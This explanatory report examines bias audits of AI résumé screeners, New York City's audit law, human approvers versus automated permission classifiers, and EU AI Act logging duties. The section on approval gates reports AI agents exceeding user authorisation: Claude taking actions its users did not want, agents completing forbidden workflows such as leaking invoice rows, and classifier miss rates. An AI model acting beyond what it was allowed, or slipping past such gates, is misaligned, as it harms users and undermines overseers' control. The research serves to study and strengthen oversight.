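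None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by a margin that remained significant after correction for the number of models tested, from 0.6 points for GPT-4o-mini to 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. The other six had no gap or one that was not significant after the correction. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap in either test.

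Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for bias when training their models and later got close to neutral. They did not test this explanation, and the supposed reversal rests on a single model from 2023. They also used only one prompt, which gave little information about each job. An employer whose screener uses a longer prompt and real résumés should not assume that it has the same gap, or even a gap in the same direction.

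The impact ratios for these gaps also depend on the underlying selection rates. A three-point gap passes the four-fifths guideline whenever the favoured group's selection rate is above 15%. The similar gap in the 2004 experiment gives a ratio of 0.67, below the guideline's 0.8 threshold, because so few applicants got callbacks.

Other recent audits have found little or no effect of names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises one by Vohra and Ravikiran, who published their analysis plan in advance and tested decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, about two would appear significant by chance on average, even if names had no effect. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames in the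 four models they tested. A smaller study could easily miss a gap of one point, so these results do not necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that whether a model was asked to rate or rank applicants could matter about as much as the applicants' demographic group. An employer whose pipeline ranks applicants should therefore test the ranking with the live prompt, rather than a simpler question that is easier to score.

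Removing names from résumés would not solve the problem. The pain-management paper cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work showing that the prose of résumés without names still revealed applicants' demographic identity. A tester can vary these signals too, for instance by changing a women's football club to a men's.

A paired test can also miss a rule that harms one group more than another. If a screener deducts points for career breaks, both copies of a résumé with a break lose the same number of points, so changing the name makes no difference. Women may still lose more interviews if they have more career breaks. An employer has good reason to run a paired test and compare selection rates, because selection rates can reveal this harm, while a paired test can reveal a name effect that other differences between applicants mask in the totals.

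### What the logs must contain

An auditor can calculate these figures only if the pipeline kept the right records. The sample trace already has some of them, namely the model and template versions, the model's score, and the recruiter's decision and edits. The fields that Bommasani and colleagues used, and the gaps that Gerchick and colleagues found in published audits, suggest what else an employer should log:

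- every application, including those the model rejected before any person read them, because a selection rate needs everyone who applied
- the position and the cutoff score in force
- the recruiter's reason for any edit or override
- an applicant number that stays the same across positions
- group data that applicants gave voluntarily and that the employer may lawfully use for the audit, kept away from the recruiters, together with a count of those who did not answer

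The last item is the hardest to obtain, and privacy law limits what an employer may collect and how long it may keep it. Missing answers can undermine an audit. Gerchick and colleagues show this by assuming that everyone whose group was unknown belonged to one group, then calculating the lowest and highest selection rates that group could have had.

In the example above, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their group. If they all belonged to group B and the model had shortlisted none of them, group B's rate would be 80 ÷ 500, or 16%. If it had shortlisted them all, the rate would be 180 ÷ 500, or 36%. Group A's rate would stay at 30%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

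Better logs would narrow this range. Suppose they show that the model shortlisted 25 of the 100 people and rejected 75. Group B's rate would be lowest, at 80 ÷ 475, if it included all 75 rejected people and none of the 25 shortlisted. It would be highest, at 105 ÷ 425, if it included all 25 shortlisted people and none of the 75 rejected. The ratio must then be between 0.56 and 0.82, which leaves doubt about whether the guideline was met but shows that group B did not do as well as group A.

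### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It began enforcing the requirement, Local Law 144, on 5 July 2023, and the law has become the main test of whether mandatory audits work.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out employers' duties under the city law that the department enforces. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The duty falls on the employer, not the supplier. A supplier's own liability is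 at issue in the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.4 may keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The law does not require the auditor to examine age or disability.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, but an employer may use a very different cutoff. Two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while one hardly appears in the top tenth. If an employer interviewed only the top tenth, the audit would show no disparity even though one group got hardly any interviews.

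Whether New York City's AI hiring law applies depends largely on how much discretion people keep. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

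An employer could therefore use human approval, which is meant to be a safeguard, as a reason not to measure results. It could add an approval gate, declare that recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and conclude that it needs no audit. That conclusion looks doubtful in the example with 1,000 applicants. If nobody reads the 740 applications that the model did not shortlist, the employer is arguably relying on the output alone for those people. But the employer itself judges whether it needs an audit, and outsiders cannot inspect that judgement.

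### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents as job seekers would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The students could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law. When they found no report, the employer might not have used such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might have hidden the report on an obscure page of its website. It might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the results and kept them private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm compliance but never noncompliance.

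Employers with poor audit results have a financial reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum penalty for not complying of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad figures could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. This may help explain why nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports, up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count towards the 53%.

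Many of these audits could not have shown whether a particular employer's hiring was fair. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers and from different types of job, the same kind of averaging that hid the problem at pymetrics. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Where real data was scarce, auditors could use test data, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its audit could not show whether real applicants were scored fairly.

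Missing information also made the audits harder to interpret. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues could check for the effect of this missing data, 70% might have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption described above. If the applicants whose race or sex was unknown had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from a different tool or different applicants.

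### Who checked the audits

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, 75% never reached the responsible agency. The agency had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

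The agency has defended itself partly by arguing that it was poorly suited to the job. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it put education first and had received few complaints. In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

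The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, given how many test calls were misrouted. Applicants also seldom know that a covered tool has assessed them, so few would know to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that conducts bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but these refusals would limit what the accepted reforms could achieve.

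Critics conclude that disclosure alone does not protect applicants. Consumer Reports, which took part in the student investigation, argues in *New Research* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits. A more favourable reading is that the law created a market for auditors and made some information public where none had been before. Wright and colleagues acknowledge both benefits, and Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits only because the law required their publication.

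The critics have the stronger case on the law's effect on discrimination, because nobody can show that it has reduced any. But the record is weak evidence against measurement itself, because employers could exempt themselves, auditors could hide differences between jobs by averaging their results, and the agency rarely checked the results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend changes that would make the audits easier to check, including a central public archive, a standard format and a version number for each tool. Bommasani and colleagues would require separate results for each position.

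Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert of 17 November, reports that the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget, more staff and a new division for data analysis. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More staff could answer complaints and read the published audits properly. They could also ask for evidence of how recruiters use the scores, which an employer would need good approval logs to provide.

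## Do human approvers catch errors and bias, or do automated checks do better?

The best evidence for letting software handle routine approval comes from programming. When Anthropic made automated checks the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it published figures on the approval prompts they replaced. Users had approved 97% of the tool's requests to carry out a single action, such as running a command, but rejected 39% of its plans for whole tasks.

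This suggests that people read plans but approve commands without reading them, although approval rates alone can't show it. Most commands are probably harmless, so a programmer who read every one carefully might also approve 97%. A user may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way. Researchers would have to show people dangerous commands to find out whether they notice the danger.

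Anthropic tested how well human approvers catch dangerous commands. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment and approve commands as they went. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier that now checks actions in place of the user blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

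Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, in which people pay less attention after many similar prompts that needed no objection. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

### What each check adds to the other

An organisation could use both checks and block a command if either the person or the classifier rejects it. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have blocked six more commands than the classifier alone.

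| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, human review and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 13.6% for human review alone and 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The testers also caught a smaller share of the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked only 5% of the commands it allowed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Perhaps commands that the classifier classifies as harmless tend to look harmless to people too. A reviewer who saw only the classifier's doubtful cases might do better than one who has to approve every command, but the study did not test this.

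These counts leave out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would score 100% despite being useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives false-alarm figures for an earlier, two-stage version. A quick first filter blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4%.

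The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. An attentive user has an advantage here because they know what they meant.

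### How far the tester study reaches

Anthropic was testing its own product and had already decided to promote the idea of fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. Someone whose own customer database was at risk might have read the commands more carefully.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This agrees with the tester study but is weaker evidence, because a language model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

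In the same data, users often skipped manual approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about commands. The classifier is much easier to justify for these users, because it replaces little or no human review.

The 89% figure applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version on tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised, and that version missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and it wrote that someone who carefully checks every action would arguably be worse off switching to the earlier version.

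In October 2026 the company announced that the automated checks would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but the published figures cover only the programming tool. Employers should be at least as careful about applying those figures to hiring as to the other apps, because people can reasonably disagree about whether to reject a particular software engineer, but not about whether a command that deletes a database is dangerous.

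### Do reviewers pay less attention over time?

The testers' sessions were short. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline over months of real work. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

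The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. The share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

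Better code could account for part of this, since the companies behind these agents updated them during the year. Suppose a reviewer always approves 85% of sound changes and 5% of faulty ones. If 30% of the changes are sound, the reviewer approves 29% of all changes (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.05). If the agents improve until 47% are sound, the approval rate rises to 43%, even though the reviewer is just as careful. Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on.

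Yu and colleagues offer several reasons to think that attention fell as well:

- The changes did not get smaller, so they probably did not get easier to review. But size says little about quality.
- Approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose. This counts against a general loosening of standards. It is also what one would expect if the agents improved and the humans did not.
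- A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. This is the most useful of the three, because an update to an agent should affect new and experienced reviewers alike. For any one reviewer, though, experience and date both only go up, and it is hard to separate their effects.

They put the most weight on a fourth finding, that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Some of that link is automatic, because approving a change usually takes less explanation than sending it back.

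Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Their study would have been more conclusive if they had checked whether changes approved late in a reviewer's sequence needed more repairs afterwards. For now, the tester study is better evidence of habituation, because its researchers knew which command was dangerous. Also, most of the GitHub reviewers' reviews did not end in approval, even in the last tenth.

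### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Bias is harder for an approver to catch than a dangerous command because each recommendation may look reasonable. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct it. They recruited 575 people in the United States online and asked them to choose job candidates, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Of these participants, 528 provided usable data.

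Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The names and the student and ethnic associations on the résumés indicated each man's group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him. In the remaining trials, participants had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could see which group each participant favoured.

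Participants did this four times for different jobs, first without recommendations and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The moderate bias either copied the rates at which three real embedding models had favoured white candidates or reversed those rates. With severe bias, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. After exclusions, including some trials with an error in the recommendations, 1,526 decisions remained.

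These are the estimates for the eight better-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Advice | Share of AI recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
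| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups alike when they had no advice, but reproduced the bias almost exactly when the advice was moderately biased. They resisted severely biased advice slightly, but still followed it in about nine in ten decisions. The results for the eight low-paid jobs were similar.

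This result is less damning than it looks because the four main candidates were equally good, so participants who followed the advice never had to pass over a better candidate for a worse one. Following a recommendation is a sensible way to break a tie, and nobody could see much of a pattern in four decisions. The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers fail to correct bias between similar candidates, but it does not show that they would reject an obviously stronger applicant on a model's advice. Still, many applicants near a cutoff are similar, and a biased score does much of its harm there.

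The effect seemed weaker among participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status. They chose candidates who went against the usual stereotypes about 13% more often. The researchers treat this as a trend because none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come simply from thinking about stereotypes beforehand.

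Scepticism helped only when the bias matched common stereotypes. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias of this kind changed decisions by only 4% on average, while equally severe bias in the other direction changed them by 49%. Recruiters who say they ignore the score may therefore still be influenced by it. People may have been on guard against stereotypical bias and failed to notice the opposite kind.

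### Professionals who knew about the bias

Wilson and colleagues tested members of the public. The European Commission's research centre ran a related experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first had other people play the applicants. For the hiring version, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They then trained two models to predict who would do well: a "generic" model that used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose between 12 pairs of applicants, with advice from one of the models or with none, and earned more if a chosen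 applicant had done well.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which strongly favoured men, as the fair one. This was despite a warning from the researchers that the generic model took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. A warning in a model card might therefore have little effect on approvers' decisions, even if it helps outsiders decide what to test.

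The professionals may have followed the biased model partly because it was more often right. In the researchers' tests, the generic hiring model was right 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, although these figures may overstate both models' accuracy. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

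The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they could overrule the model to choose them. An employer with a fair model can still get biased results from its approvers. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuously monitoring the outcomes of these decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

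### Recruiters who made a shortlist fairer

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports more encouraging evidence from a real workplace: Jobindex, a Danish job portal and recruitment agency where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a model that matches CVs to job advertisements has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they may use or skip.

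Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, using data from 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. This ratio works like an impact ratio, with 1 meaning equal rates.

| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
| --- | --- |
| Model's top picks, with no human choice | 0.71 |
| Recruiters' choices from the model's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own searches after seeing the list | 0.88 |
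| Recruiters' choices from the list and their searches together | 0.85 |
| Recruiters' searches when they skipped the list | 0.81 |

The first four rows cover the same 37,070 vacancies, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is a fair sign that the recruiters' choices reduced the gap. The last row covers other vacancies, and recruiters decided when to skip the list, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the kinds of job involved. The ratios also do not account for who was qualified for each vacancy, so the right figure may not be 1.

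Kaya and Bogers suggest that careful attention explains the improvement. The ratio was lowest among candidates whose entries recruiters only saw, higher among those whose CVs they opened, and highest among those they contacted. But Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters. It showed names and photos until 2021, and Kaya and Bogers think the model may have learned its bias from recruiters' choices in that period. If so, the later recruiters corrected the model mainly because they could no longer see the details that had misled earlier ones. Wilson's participants, by contrast, saw each candidate's name and associations, and had four minutes.

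An employer could copy several features of the Danish arrangement. The recruiters could look beyond the model's suggestions, they had far more candidates than they needed, and they did not have to approve or reject a finished decision.

### Designing a better approval screen

Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures reflect bad approval screens more than bad approvers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026).

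Some actions look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Later the agent asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the individual invoices. A person who sees only the final request cannot know that.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens:

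- The **conventional** screen gave a short description of the action.
- The **exact-action** screen added the precise details of what the agent would do.
- The **full-log** screen also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order of time.
- The **consequence** screen contained the same facts as the full log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, such as that the attachment came from individual invoice rows. It did not say whether this broke the user's instructions.

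Each volunteer judged 12 requests, of which six were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen cut unsafe approvals by more than half compared with the first. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information better may have helped further, but the evidence is weak because only 20 people used each screen. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the one before it, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The consequence screen gave no advantage when the danger depended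 on several steps in sequence.

The better screens also took about twice as long to use as the conventional one. Someone who decides 100 requests a day would spend roughly 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and would refuse a few more safe ones. If an employer installs a better screen but keeps its old speed targets, recruiters may stop reading it.

Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Even with the conventional screen, they stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, stopped it 13.6% of the time. The people and tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that people are poor at spotting rare problems. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

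They also tested the software behind the consequence screen as a gate with no person involved. With one AI agent, it cut the share of test runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 43.3% to 5.0%, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. They conclude that software should handle the cases it can decide and that people are most valuable where its result is uncertain. Their software has a separate verdict for missing evidence, so a system could pass those cases to a reviewer with a note of what is missing.

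Another way to improve approval is to ask the user once, at the end. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did to the files and undo its own mistakes, and the user still gets prompts about sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. In 11 other tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the remaining three were held for the user's final review.

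A user might still not notice the problem in that review. Holding changes back also works only for actions that can wait. A rejection email can sit in a queue until a recruiter has looked at the whole batch, but nobody can take back a leaked password. Guarded commits make an action impossible without approval, but that doesn't help if the approver doesn't read what they are approving.

### How often to ask a person

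Asking for more approvals could make a system less safe if reviewers run out of attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this in a simulation without human reviewers.

In the model, an automatic guard gives each of 125 actions by a programming agent a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

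reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review, and a 20% chance from the 65th on. Turan varied the threshold to find the safest share of actions to send for review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
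| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard is safest when it sends the reviewer a moderate number of actions, because its own mistakes go unchecked if it sends too few, and the reviewer is worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive if it sends too many.

Turan says this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The model also assumes that fresh reviewers make no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. Nor does it account for reviewers recovering during breaks. An employer should therefore not adopt 64% as a target, but could record where in a recruiter's queue each mistake occurred and shorten the queue if mistakes cluster towards the end.

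### What a field trial would need to measure

There is good evidence that the classifier did far better than people clicking through prompts at deciding whether to let a programming agent run a clearly dangerous command. There is also fairly good evidence that people follow biased advice when choosing between similar candidates. None of these studies tested an automated check against a recruiter deciding whether to reject one applicant, or against a loan officer or a doctor.

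Automated checks could catch some hiring mistakes. A simple rule could have stopped the software engineer's application before anyone scored it, by comparing the number of pages in the file with the number that the extracted text covered. Software could also check the email address and the version of the job criteria. Judging whether three years of Go programming counts as backend experience is less suited to automation, because there may be no agreed answer to test a classifier against. No check on a single application, human or automatic, is likely to reveal a bias that shows up only in selection rates.

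A trial could randomly assign recruiters to three groups. The first would see the model's score and reason, as now. The second would record their own view before seeing them. For the third, software would check every application first and send only the doubtful ones to a recruiter. The employer would add a few invented applications with known faults, such as a missing page or a score based on the wrong criteria, to count how many each group caught without putting real applicants at risk.

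To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of faults caught from 14% to 25%, the trial would need about 200 faulty applications for each arrangement, and more if some recruiters are much better than others. The faults would also have to be rare, or recruiters would start looking for them. If one in every 100 applications were faulty, each arrangement would need at least 20,000 applications. Few employers have that many, but a supplier that serves many employers might.

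The researchers would also need to measure how many sound applications each arrangement delayed, the selection rate for each group of applicants, and the time recruiters spent. They should run the trial for several months, since recruiters have little time in the first week to form a habit of clicking "approve".

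## How much must be recorded, and for how long?

Someone investigating the rejected software engineer's complaint would want the whole trace, including the full text of the résumé and prompt. They would also want the employer to keep these records for years, because some complaints arrive late and some patterns appear only across thousands of applications.

The people in those records have reasons to want less data kept, and for less time. A résumé contains an address, a work history and perhaps a career break for illness. The log also times every decision by staff member 214, so a manager could use it to rank recruiters by speed. Anyone who breaks into the data store gets all of this at once. An employer can breach European law by keeping too little or too much.

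### What the AI Act requires of a résumé screener

The EU AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the résumé screener would almost certainly qualify. The duties will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

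The employer in the running example adapted a general-purpose model and uses the result under its own name, so it is probably both provider and deployer. An employer that bought a finished screener would normally be only the deployer.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (current text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after release, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not list explaining an individual decision to the person it affected as a purpose of the logs.

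Article 12 does not list what a résumé-screening system has to record. It gives such a list only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. A hiring log has to identify the recruiter only if that information is relevant to one of Article 12's general purposes. It probably is, but a provider could argue otherwise.

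Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An inspector in the ninth year could therefore read how the employer designed its screener but might find no record of how it was used on any applicant.

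Suppose these rules had applied to the sample trace, which runs from 9 to 11 March. An employer that kept logs for only six months could delete the entry about the lost page on 9 September and the recruiter's decision on 11 September. If the complaint arrived on 20 September, the record of the missing page would be gone.

The six-month minimum looks too short for hiring. In Ireland, where the example employer has its office, a rejected applicant normally has six months to bring a discrimination complaint and can ask for an extension to twelve. A suitable retention period would presumably cover at least the time applicants have to complain, plus some time for the complaint to reach the employer.

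The duty is also limited to logs "under their control". If a supplier runs the screener on its own servers, the employer may hold only the scores, so the employer's contract should give it access to the remaining records. If the recruiter types their reasons into a separate HR program, the duty may not cover them, because it applies to logs that the high-risk system generates automatically.

### Who may oversee the screener

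Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate, they must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. A "reject" button would not be enough for the recruiter in the example, who could not tell from the screen that half of the résumé was missing.

Biometric identification is the only case in which the article requires confirmation before anyone acts. Two people must separately verify a match, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article does not require a person to approve every rejection.

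Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An employer could comply by showing recruiters a warning, but this may achieve little. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals followed a biased model despite a warning.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Staff member 214 therefore needs the power to overrule the score and enough knowledge of software jobs to judge when to do so. Support could reasonably include enough time to read the file, although the article sets no minimum. The deployer must also tell applicants that it is using the system.

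A job title alone would be poor evidence of any of this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as evidence. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, when they should intervene and who they can refer a case to. An employer with the role-based approvals described earlier would already have most of this information.

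### Why the duties start in December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months without changing the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

Sources differ on when the EU adopted this regulation. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, records the Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and a final date of 8 July. The regulation appeared there on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

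The official argument for delay is that compliance would have been more expensive because companies lacked the technical standards and national authorities they needed. A provider that built its logging system in early 2026 would have had to guess which events an inspector would look for, and might have had to rebuild the system later. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the supporting standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

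In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU has postponed the AI Act's deadline without fixing the problems behind the delay. Raposo wants lighter rules for high-risk systems and thinks the Act's main problems lie in its design. For example, the same standards must cover fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that works in one may mean little in another. A provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives.

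Another objection to the official case is legal. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli points out that the standards are voluntary, because a company can show compliance in other ways. The law does require national authorities to enforce it, so Caroli considers the member states' own delays an even more important factor.

The delay looks partly justified for logging. A European logging standard is due at the end of May 2027, which would give providers about six months to adopt it if the date holds. But nobody needs a standard to keep existing logs for six months or to give a recruiter the authority to overrule a score. The EU could have let those duties start on time and postponed only the more technical ones.

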